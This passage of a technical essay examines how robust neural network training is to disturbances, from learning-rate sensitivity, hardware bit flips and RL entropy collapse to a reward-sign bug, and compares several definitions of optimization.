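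### Widening the range or fixing its centre

Several now-standard techniques make the learning rate easier to choose. QK-norm, which normalizes the queries and keys in the attention layers, had the most striking effect in the 2023 sweeps. It allowed a 1.2-billion-weight model to train at a learning rate of 0.3, more than 2,000 times the K2 flagship's. It made models of every size less sensitive to the learning rate, but larger models were still more sensitive than smaller ones.

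Most transformers also normalize the signal that passes between layers by dividing each list of d numbers by its root mean square. The numbers then have a typical size of 1, but one can still reach √d if the others are near zero. The K2 Team split the list into k groups and normalized each separately, which lowers this limit to √(d/k). In the 32B model, with 5,120 numbers in four groups, the limit falls from about 72 to 36. The team credits the change with substantially better stability. But the 7B model also used four groups and still needed 43 rollbacks.

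A longer warm-up also lowered sensitivity, most clearly in the larger models, which could not train stably at 0.3 without one. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) found that the best warm-up length depended on both the peak rate and the length of the run. It trained a 100-million-weight model with Muon 30 times, using six warm-up lengths at each of five peak rates.

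Some of the apparent narrowness comes from changing one setting while leaving a related one alone. Common versions of AdamW multiply weight decay by the learning rate, so raising the rate also strengthens the pull towards zero. Separating the two lowered sensitivity. The K2 Team describes the connection with the quantity

1/(ηλT)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the number of steps. It gives the share of the run over which weight decay fades out earlier values of the weights. For the 3.7B model it is about 4 percent. Doubling η would cut it to 2 percent unless the engineers also halved λ.

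Width-aware scaling addresses the centre of the range. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. An Adam step moves every weight by about η, and if these moves line up with the inputs, the sum changes by about nη times the size of a typical input. Widening the layer from 256 to 4,096 units at the same learning rate can therefore make each step's effect 16 times as large. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, compensates by making the learning rate for hidden weights proportional to 1/n, as *Dobb* (2026) explains. (At fixed depth, the number of weights grows roughly as n², so the K2 rule also amounts to 1/n.)

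In the sweeps by Wortsman and colleagues, μP kept the best learning rate about the same as models grew wider but did not reduce sensitivity to it. That may be enough in practice, since an engineer who knows the best rate can work within a narrow range around it. Depth needs its own correction. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that, with a combination of Muon and AdamW, one extension of μP kept the best rate roughly fixed across both width and depth, while another failed to do so across depths.

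### A fractal edge

A sweep of seven learning rates shows only roughly where training starts to fail. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the edge in detail by training very small networks millions of times. Each had 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and a single output, with 272 weights in total. In the main version, full-batch gradient descent trained each network on 272 random examples, usually for 500 steps, with a separate learning rate for each layer. One image combined 4,096 values of each rate, which required almost 17 million runs, all with the same starting weights and data.

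Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on the boundary between settings that converged and settings that diverged, doubling the magnification about 50 times. New detail kept appearing across a more than ten-billionfold range of scales, until neighbouring settings were too close together to distinguish in 64-bit arithmetic. The same happened in five variations of the experiment. Two changed the network's activation function, one used mini-batches, one used a single training example, and one varied the average starting weight together with a shared learning rate.

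The fractal dimension D measures how intricate such a boundary is. If you cover the boundary with square boxes of side s, the number of boxes you need grows as s to the power −D. Halving the side doubles the number for a smooth curve (D = 1) and quadruples it for a filled area (D = 2). *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which describes similar boundaries in transformers, lists the dimensions Sohl-Dickstein found as 1.17 to 1.98, with 1.55 for the mini-batch version.

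The dimension determines how much it helps to control the settings more precisely. Each box has an area of s², so the boxes together cover an area proportional to s^(2 − D). This is roughly the area in which an error of size s could change the outcome. With a smooth boundary (D = 1), ten times better precision makes that area ten times smaller. The same improvement makes it only 2.8 times smaller at D = 1.55, and less than 5 percent smaller at D = 1.98.

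This unpredictability is limited to the boundary of the workable region, the only place where Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure. A learning rate well inside the region has only workable rates around it. The Mandelbrot set, the best-known fractal, is similar. It contains every number c for which z stays bounded when z → z² + c is repeated from zero. Its boundary is endlessly intricate, but every c within ¼ of zero is in the set. For such a c, if z is no larger than ½, then z² + c is no larger than ¼ + ¼ = ½, so z never grows past ½.

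A fractal edge doesn't require a complicated network either. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal edges by adding a cosine ripple to simple losses, once the ripple was strong enough to make them non-convex. The square-root program has a related pattern in its starting values, where the bands leading to each root get narrower towards the rim.

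These maps are a limited guide to real training, because they show where training avoids blowing up rather than where it works well. A run counted as converged if the average of its last 20 losses was below its starting loss, which is a very loose target. The edge also matters more than its small area suggests. In a blog post on the experiment, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) writes that the best learning rate in a sweep is typically the largest one that still converges. Tuning for speed therefore moves settings towards the edge, and engineers who want a reliable run have to accept slower training.

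### When the hardware makes mistakes

Even when the settings are right, the computer may fail to carry them out. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong result without any error signal. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 such incidents, caused by 13 faulty processors, in 35 million processor-hours of language model training at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 processors would have about one incident every eight days. Google has estimated one every week or two for its Gemini models.

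Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. The other 15 may have been harmless or may have done harm that nobody noticed.

These faults come and go, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary instability. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. At least six had loss spikes, at varying steps, which engineers eventually traced to a defective processor. By contrast, in five attempts to resume the K2 flagship from step 199,500, the loss spiked within a few steps of the same point. That pattern fits a dangerous training state better than a faulty chip, although some chips fail only on particular inputs and could produce the same pattern.

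*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared identical models trained on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. During pre-training, the loss was nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty machines gradually drifted away from those on the healthy ones. They drifted at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. This matches the earlier finding that the size of a disturbance is a poor predictor of how far the weights finally move.

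Fine-tuning was riskier. On a reading comprehension test, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8 percent. Two faulty machines caused loss spikes partway through, but training recovered and both models scored 90.3 percent. On a third faulty machine, the spike came near the end of training and the model scored zero. It might have recovered too if training had continued.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (*TrainSDC*, 2026) flipped bits during training to test how much corruption it can tolerate. They trained models with about 1 billion and 0.6 billion weights for 814 steps and corrupted the calculations at nearly every step. With 10 numbers corrupted each time, the final losses were 0.017 and 0.023 higher than in undisturbed runs. With 100,000, both runs diverged.

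A single flipped bit can do so much damage because it can change a number's exponent. In bfloat16, eight bits hold the exponent, and flipping one of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2, 4, 16, 256 or more, depending on which bit flips. Flipping the highest turns 0.001 into about 3 × 10³⁵. Flipping a bit from 1 to 0 makes the number smaller, which usually does less harm. To protect the gradients, Xia and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing them and divided them by the same factor afterwards, so that more of the exponent bits were already 1 during the calculation, when a flip might occur.

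The location of the fault also mattered. In separate tests on two smaller models, faults in the feed-forward layers caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but these faded. Faults in the queries and keys caused small jumps but the most lasting damage, probably because they changed what the attention layers learned from later examples. The size of the initial jump can therefore be a misleading measure of lasting damage.

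The clearest link between hardware faults and the choice of settings comes from Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*. They trained a language model for 5,000 steps on a healthy machine and on 12 faulty ones:

| Learning rate | β₂ | Loss on healthy machine | Worst result on faulty machines | Machines more than 0.5% worse |
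|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | One run diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | 0.27% higher | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | 3.08% higher | 6 |

With a faulty machine, training diverged at the same learning rate that gave the lowest loss on healthy hardware. A sweep on healthy machines would have led to that rate without revealing the risk.

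The danger was greatest early in training. When Pei and colleagues took a healthy checkpoint from step 2,000 and continued at the same high rate on the faulty machines, the worst final loss was only 0.05 percent higher. Gradient clipping had not prevented the earlier divergence. If one corrupted number dominates the gradient, a clipped step still goes in the wrong direction.

### Is the optimizer more fragile than the network?

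If training has the same kind of duality as Flint's robot and vase, it should tolerate changes to the weights better than changes to the code and settings that update them.

Some hardware faults fit this prediction well. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a chip corrupted the bookkeeping that assigns tokens to experts, so the sizes of two lists no longer matched and the program crashed. But in the experiment by Xia and colleagues, thousands of corrupted numbers inside the network's calculations raised the loss only slightly.

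Other evidence doesn't fit as neatly. The learning rate and the gradients both belong to the part that optimizes, yet a normalized transformer can train across a thousandfold range of learning rates, and pre-training succeeded despite gradient errors of a few percent. The most fragile parts seem to be those whose values can't be approximately right, such as the sign in the update rule or the size of a list. Training works nearly as well when the learning rate is 10 percent too high, but one extra item in a list can end the run.

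The comparison between weights and settings is also somewhat unfair, because the two kinds of disturbance last for different lengths of time. If the learning rate in plain gradient descent is ten times too high for a single step, the weights move ten times as far in that step. This is the same as disturbing the weights once, and training may well recover. If the rate stays ten times too high, every step is disturbed. Part of the optimizer's apparent fragility therefore comes from the change being permanent.

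Training depends on conditions it can't restore, but that alone doesn't disqualify it as an optimizing system. Arguably, every optimizing system depends on such conditions. A tree needs water, and a ball can't roll to the bottom of a valley that someone has filled in. Flint's definition requires only that a system reach its target from the states in its basin, and a state with broken code can lie outside that basin.

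But a system can meet that definition without being very robust, and the tree is more robust than a training run. Almost every living cell in the tree carries a full copy of its genetic instructions, so the instructions survive the loss of a branch. By contrast, if someone overwrites a training run's learning rate, ordinary updates will not restore it.

Engineers can add some of the missing redundancy. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, used a program that checked for suspicious weight updates and recomputed the latest step when it found one, which limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Xia and colleagues computed every query and key twice and compared the results. This check and their other safeguards kept the final loss within 0.001 of an undisturbed run's, even with 100,000 numbers corrupted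 at a time, and slowed training by only 2 to 7 percent.

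## What happens when the data or the objective shifts during training?

Most of the runs described so far had a fixed loss, or one that engineers changed once or twice. Some kinds of training have no fixed loss, because each update also changes what the next update should do. When such a run goes wrong, training may have failed to meet the objective, the objective may have changed, or the people who wrote it may have specified it badly.

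### Two networks with opposed objectives

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into data such as images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training makes the discriminator better at this and the generator's images harder to tell from real ones. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) explains that GANs therefore don't minimize any single criterion. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither network can lower its own loss unless the other changes.

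The smallest example has two players who each control one number. The first changes x to lower the product xy, and the second changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both take a gradient step at the same moment, then

x → x − ηy

y → y + ηx

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each such step multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from the solution, by exactly 1 + η². With η = 0.1, a step from (1, 1) leads to (0.9, 1.1), and the squared distance grows from 2 to 2.02. The distance itself grows by a factor of √1.01 at each step, so it is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. The product xy does not reliably show this growth, because it is zero whenever either number is zero, however large the other is.

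Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With η at 0.01, the players take 10,000 steps to make the same number of turns around the solution, and their distance from it still grows 1.65-fold. In the limit of infinitely small steps, they circle the solution forever at their starting distance (*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, 2018). *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces the result for simultaneous steps to a 1983 book.

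If the players take turns instead, so that y responds to the new value of x, their distance from the equilibrium stays bounded. At η = 0.1 it varies by about 5 percent over each orbit. Like Flint's satellite, the game moves to a new orbit after a push and doesn't return to the old one.

A different update rule can make the players converge. In extrapolation, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1), where the gradient has a small inward component, so the real step ends at (0.99, 0.1). Each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴, or 0.9901, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times closer. The average of their positions over time also converges if the players take turns, but not if they move simultaneously.

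Changing the objective is another remedy. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) penalizes the squared slope of the discriminator. In the xy game, this amounts to a steady pull of y towards zero:

y → y + η(x − γy)

With γ at 0.5 and η at 0.1, the distance shrinks by an average of 2 percent per step, even when both players move at once.

The xy game is an extreme case because its motion is purely rotational. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) proves that with infinitely small steps, GANs with the usual losses converge once they are close enough to a suitable equilibrium, unless part of their motion is a pure rotation. Better update rules also help less in practice than in the game. When Gidel and colleagues applied their update rule to a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, two standard measures of image quality improved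 by 4 to 6 percent.

Under Flint's definition, the xy game is an optimizing system with extrapolation but not with simultaneous steps, which reach the target only if they start there. Whether opposed objectives prevent convergence therefore depends on the update rule as well as the objectives.

### Mode collapse

A generator can also produce convincing images of only a few kinds, a failure called mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers first observed it in GANs. It can happen because an ordinary discriminator scores each image separately. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator minimizes its loss by producing only the image with the best score. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator switches to another.

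In 2016, Metz and colleagues trained a GAN on points arranged in eight clusters around a ring. The generator's points gathered in one cluster, then moved to another, and never settled. When each generator update accounted for the discriminator's next several updates, the points spread over all eight clusters. The same year, Salimans and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which the discriminator compared the images in a batch with one another so that it could use repetition as a sign that images were generated.

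A GAN has a well-defined intended target, the full variety of the data, and a collapsed GAN misses it. But until the discriminator learns to reject a repeated image, the generator can get a low loss by producing only that image.

### A model that generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The next answers come from the updated model, so every step changes the data as well as the weights. Much recent work uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

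GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the rest. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

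Engineers monitor the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Two tokens with probabilities of 95 and 5 percent have an entropy of 0.20, and at 99 and 1 percent the entropy is 0.06. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring alternatives.

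Such a fall, called entropy collapse, is common. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models with three algorithms. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual gain in performance. They fitted performance R to entropy H with the curve

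R = −a exp(H) + b

which predicts that performance can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero.

They attributed the fall in entropy to a correlation between a token's probability and its advantage. Making a common token more likely concentrates the probabilities, while making a rare one more likely spreads them out. In their runs, tokens with high advantages tended to be likely already, so entropy kept falling. They restricted the updates on the tokens that contributed most to this correlation. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the software they used, one version of this remedy raised a 32-billion-weight model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2. A 7-billion-weight model improved less, from 38.6 to 40.6.

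*DAPO* (2025) identifies another cause in GRPO itself. To keep updates small, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the answer. A token at 90 percent never reaches this limit, but a token at 1 percent can rise only to about 1.2 percent before the model writes new answers. Reaching 10 percent therefore takes about 13 rounds. The engineers raised the limit to 1.28, which shortens this to about 10 rounds, and entropy stayed higher.

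With the higher limit and several other changes, the engineers' model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 50 percent. The higher limit contributed only 2 of the 20 points. The largest contribution, 8 points, came from replacing questions that the model always or never answered correctly, because the answers to such questions all have an advantage of zero. The engineers added the changes one at a time, so the contribution of each may depend on the order.

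Entropy is an imperfect guide to whether training is going well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models could keep improving without losing entropy, and that entropy's relation to performance varied greatly between tasks, so the fitted curve is not a general law. Entropy can also rise so high that noise overwhelms the learning signal. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that the higher limit from *DAPO* prevented collapse but not a later stall in performance. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) therefore proposes discarding selected answers so that entropy follows a chosen curve, and reports better results than earlier methods.

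In most of these runs the reward rose, so training was moving towards its target. But the reward stayed below what the same model could reach with a modified algorithm, apparently because the model stopped trying alternatives too early.

### Right answers of fewer kinds

Training can also succeed completely by its own measure and still narrow the model's answers. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with several right answers, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points match. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. They measured variety as the probability that two right answers to the same problem are different solutions:

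1 − Σ q²

where each q is the share of right answers that one solution accounts for. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, this measure doesn't rise simply because the model is right more often.

When a 3-billion-weight model was trained with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, the variety of its solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, while accuracy held or improved. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22.

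Leading models also give little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but its eight answers for each graph contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Even 512 attempts per problem left many known solutions unfound. These tests don't show that reinforcement learning caused the narrowing, because d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of the models to compare them with.

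A small calculation shows how the narrowing can arise although the reward treats all right answers alike. Suppose a model gives one right answer with a probability of 30 percent, another with 10 percent, and a wrong answer with 60 percent. Each answer has its own logit, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0. The average update to an answer's logit is proportional to

p (r − r̄)

where p is its probability, r its reward and r̄ the model's average reward. The first right answer's logit therefore rises three times as fast as the second's, simply because the model produces it three times as often. This widens the gap in probability, which makes the next difference larger still. With very small steps, the model is eventually right 99 percent of the time, and by then the first answer makes up 96 percent of its right answers, compared with 75 percent at the start:

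| | First right answer | Second right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Reward alone, once 99% of answers are right | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Best model under reward and penalty (β = 0.2) | 74% | 25% | 1% |

The last row adds a penalty for leaving the original model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers, where π is an answer's probability under the new model and π₀ its probability under the original one. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best model under this combined objective has

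π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Both right answers have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies them equally and their original ratio of three to one survives.

When a question has two correct answers and there is no penalty, a model earns the maximum reward by always giving either one or by mixing them. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best model approaches one of these reward-maximizing models, the original model with its wrong answers filtered out. By contrast, if a graded reward scores one output highest, the best model produces only that output as β approaches zero (*Beyond the Dirac Delta*, 2026).

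The penalty protects less reliably in practice, because a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman tested this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. The model chose each token based only on the one before it, so it couldn't use the first token when choosing the last. With β at 0.2, it gave 97 percent of its probability to the three right sequences, out of nine, that repeat a single token. With β at 0.1, it gave 97 percent to just one sequence. Another model of this kind could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but it would have been right less often, and a small β makes the reward outweigh the penalty. Collapse also occurred at small β in a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly, because the early updates moved it in the wrong direction.

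*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that a strong penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy on the training problems, and that it could limit a weak model's improvement. *DAPO* left the penalty out because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its original state.

d'Aliberti and colleagues found an alternative that avoids much of this trade-off. Their method saves one example of each right solution that the model discovers and trains on all the saved solutions equally often, however rarely the model now produces them. In a model with half a billion weights, this nearly doubled both the share of problems solved within eight attempts and the effective number of solutions. On two of the five kinds of problem, though, a penalty preserved more variety, because the original model was already varied. The saved examples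 can only include solutions that the model has found at least once.

These runs reached the target if the target is a high rate of right answers. If the engineers also wanted variety, they specified the target badly, because the reward did not include it.

### When the reward collapses

In other runs the reward itself falls. Most systems generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. Both use the same weights, but they round differently and add numbers in a different order, so the updates use slightly different token probabilities from those used to generate the answers.

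*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether a mismatch between the generating program's probabilities and the training program's is enough to ruin a run. It compared vLLM, a standard generating program, with VeXact, one written to match the training program's probabilities exactly. With vLLM, a 30-billion-weight model improved until about step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the score 0.534. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, which is strong evidence that it caused the breakdown.

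The reward of a smaller model trained with GRPO stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. The partial recovery is weak evidence of robustness, because the mismatch was still disturbing every update.

The average mismatch was small, but for some tokens the two programs' probabilities differed by a factor of almost 2.7. In a separate test, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantages, compared with none with VeXact.

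Exact matching slows generation, so engineers also use partial remedies. In the GRPO experiment, limiting the influence of badly mismatched tokens and discarding the worst answers kept the reward close to VeXact's. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists other remedies, including a 16-bit number format with finer precision than bfloat16. For mixture-of-experts models, engineers can record which experts the generating program used and make the training program use the same ones.

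*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows with the noise in the gradients as the model changes, and so is not just a fixed numerical error. It reports stable training with a program that adjusts the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer. The two accounts are compatible, because differences in rounding create the mismatch and the course of training may determine how large it becomes.

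These runs failed to reach their target, even though it hadn't changed. A fault in the system that computed the updates affected every step, so the runs had no undisturbed period in which to recover.

### A reversed sign

An accident at OpenAI shows what can happen when the objective changes but the machinery keeps working. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue passages of fiction, in one task in a positive and happy style. People chose the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its prediction r became the reward. Training maximized

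r − β log(π/π₀)

The second term is again the KL penalty, which here also kept the text coherent. In a similar test without it, the model's samples were mostly strings of repeated words.

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two errors apparently cancelled for the penalty, so it still kept the model's output close to natural language. Meanwhile, training rewarded the text that people would rate lowest instead of highest. The instructions told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

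This is a clear case of retargetability, since a very small change gave the system a different target and it still optimized. The penalty gave the reversed objective a definite target, a distribution proportional to π₀ exp(−r/β). In the three-answer example, reversing the reward with β at 0.2 gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.6 percent, so the new target is as narrow as the old one. Reversing an ordinary loss is usually less orderly, because the loss can rise without limit.

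The bug had changed the objective, and training successfully optimized the new one, guided partly by human ratings that were correct. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater stop a run that was going wrong. The incident was a single accident without measurements, so it shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often training would still optimize this well after one.

### Networks that stop learning new tasks

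Engineers sometimes change the objective on purpose by training one network on many tasks in turn. The network usually forgets earlier tasks, which is unsurprising because the new loss doesn't measure performance on them. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated a more basic problem, which they call loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually loses its ability to learn new tasks.

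Dohare and colleagues turned ImageNet into a long sequence of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about as good as a linear network. The same decline appeared with many architectures and optimizers, and in 2024 they reported it in reinforcement learning as well.

A network can lose plasticity when its ReLU units stop learning. If earlier training has left a unit's input negative for every example, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero, so the unit is stuck, much as the square-root program is stuck at exactly zero. This is probably not the whole explanation. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites other work that attributes the problem to changes in the curvature of the loss. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives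 theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks keep their plasticity, which suggests that nonlinear units are part of the cause. But linear networks can learn only linear functions of their inputs, so replacing nonlinear units with linear ones isn't a general solution.

Dohare and colleagues found that pulling the weights towards zero substantially reduced the loss of plasticity, particularly when they also added noise to the weights. This combination resembles shrink-and-perturb, and is another case where a disturbance helps training reach its target. They also proposed continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least-used units after each example. The algorithm makes this repair without an engineer having to notice that learning has slowed, and networks trained with it appeared to keep their plasticity indefinitely.

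These experiments changed the task deliberately, and each new task was well specified. The networks did worse on later tasks because of the weights they started from. Fresh random weights lie in the basin of attraction for good performance on the 2,000th task, but the weights left by the previous 1,999 tasks may not. Ordinary training is therefore easy to retarget once or a few times, but after many changes it can stop being an optimizing system for the next task.

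## Do different definitions of optimization agree about training?

Under Flint's definition, whether training counts as optimization depends on how it responds to disturbance. Other definitions depend on how good the result is or how the algorithm works, so the experiments with noise, pruning and restarts are much less relevant to them. We can compare the definitions by applying each one to the same training run, in which Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 for 25,000 steps to sort photographs into ten classes. The trained network labelled about 89 percent of new images correctly.

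### How improbable is the result?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that we measure optimization by how unlikely its result would otherwise be. If p is the probability that chance alone would produce an outcome at least as good as the actual one, the optimization power in bits is

−log₂ p

A random guess among ten classes is right one time in ten, so the probability of labelling all 100 images correctly by chance is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, or 332 bits. The probability of getting at least 89 right is about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, or 250 bits. A network that does no better than chance scores about one bit.

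These numbers depend on the test and the baseline as well as the training. A perfect network would score 332 bits on 100 images and 3,322 bits on 1,000. Compared with a simple classifier that gets each image right half the time, a perfect score on 100 images is worth only 100 bits. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), one commenter argued that choosing this baseline is practically the whole problem.

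The score also doesn't depend on how the result came about. Copying a trained ResNet-20 from a disk gets the same 250 bits as training one. The same commenter imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first would count as vastly more optimization.

Recovery from disturbance therefore doesn't affect a single run's score, though unreliable training lowers the average. If half of all runs label every image correctly and the other half diverge and do no better than chance, the average score is about 167 bits. Scott Garrabrant's alternative, described in *Optimisation Measures* (2023), penalizes unreliability more. It measures the smallest change to the baseline, in KL divergence, that would match the average quality of the results. These runs average 55 correct labels out of 100. Guesses that were each right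 55 percent of the time would match that average, and they differ from random guessing by only 90 bits. If every run is perfect, both measures give 332 bits.

Garrabrant's measure isn't a simple average over outcomes, and there is a reason not to use one. *Optimisation Measures* proves that any measure that averages in this way and meets five other natural requirements is the expected value of a rescaled utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), so it measures little more than how good the results were.

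Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* says it is useful to speak of optimization when we can't predict the intermediate steps of a system we have disturbed but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The ResNet-20 fits this well. If we change one weight at the start of training, we can't predict the final weights, but we can easily predict the final loss.

### Does the algorithm search?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible weights. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this definition very "mechanistic"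 and named Flint's as one of several alternatives.

By this definition, training the ResNet-20 is optimization from the first step. It would still be optimization if the learning rate were so high that the run diverged, because the algorithm would be the same. A tree isn't an optimizer, although it recovers from much worse damage. In the game where one player lowers xy and the other raises it, each player searches for a better value, so each is an optimizer even when the pair spirals away from the solution. Under Flint's definition, the pair is not an optimizing system.

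A program that fits a straight line by solving an equation in one pass is harder to classify. In a comment on *The ground of optimization*, John Wentworth objected that such a calculation looks like optimization but has no path towards a target. Flint replied that practical methods for solving such equations usually work by repeated improvement too. There is still good reason to treat a one-pass calculation differently from gradient descent, because overwriting an intermediate number makes the one-pass answer wrong, whereas gradient descent will correct the error. The two programs are equal by Yudkowsky's measure because they find the same line.

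### Selection and control

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimization" for two different things. A selection process can try any option and gets feedback on each, and only its final choice has to be good. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and every decision affects what it can do next.

Demski classes SGD as selection rather than control. A loss spike at step 10,000 does no harm if the network is good at step 25,000. Engineers can also return to a checkpoint, because trying one set of weights doesn't prevent them from trying another. A missile that has missed can't go back. So selection doesn't require recovery from disturbance, although recovery saves time, whereas correcting disturbances is most of what a controller does.

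Demski points out that an efficient search also contains some control, because each choice of what to try next uses up computing time. Gradient descent makes only small changes to the current weights, so a spike that sets training back 500 steps is a loss when the compute budget is fixed. Reinforcement learning of language models looks even more like control, since the model's current answers become the data for its next update. Demski was unsure whether the distinction separates two kinds of system or two ways of analysing one, and training is a good argument for the second view.

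One commenter on *Selection vs Control* suggested that internal search is a special case of Flint's concept, because a search that converges moves the program's state towards a small set of states. This argument holds only if the search converges, which the experiments are meant to test.

| Definition | What it depends on | Must the system recover from disturbances? | ResNet-20 run that succeeds | The same run if it diverges |
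|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability | The final result | No | About 250 bits | About 1 bit |
| Internal search | The algorithm | No | An optimizer | Still an optimizer |
| Selection | Trying options and choosing one | No | Successful selection | Failed selection |
| Control | Results along a single path | Yes, if disturbances occur | Successful control | Failed control |
| Optimizing system | The tendency across many starts and disturbances | Yes | Weak evidence in favour | Weak evidence against |

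### Is an optimizing system just an attractor?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a review of *The ground of optimization* that the part of Flint's definition about disturbances is redundant. A system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, still move to the target. Without the redundant part, the definition describes what mathematicians call an attractor.

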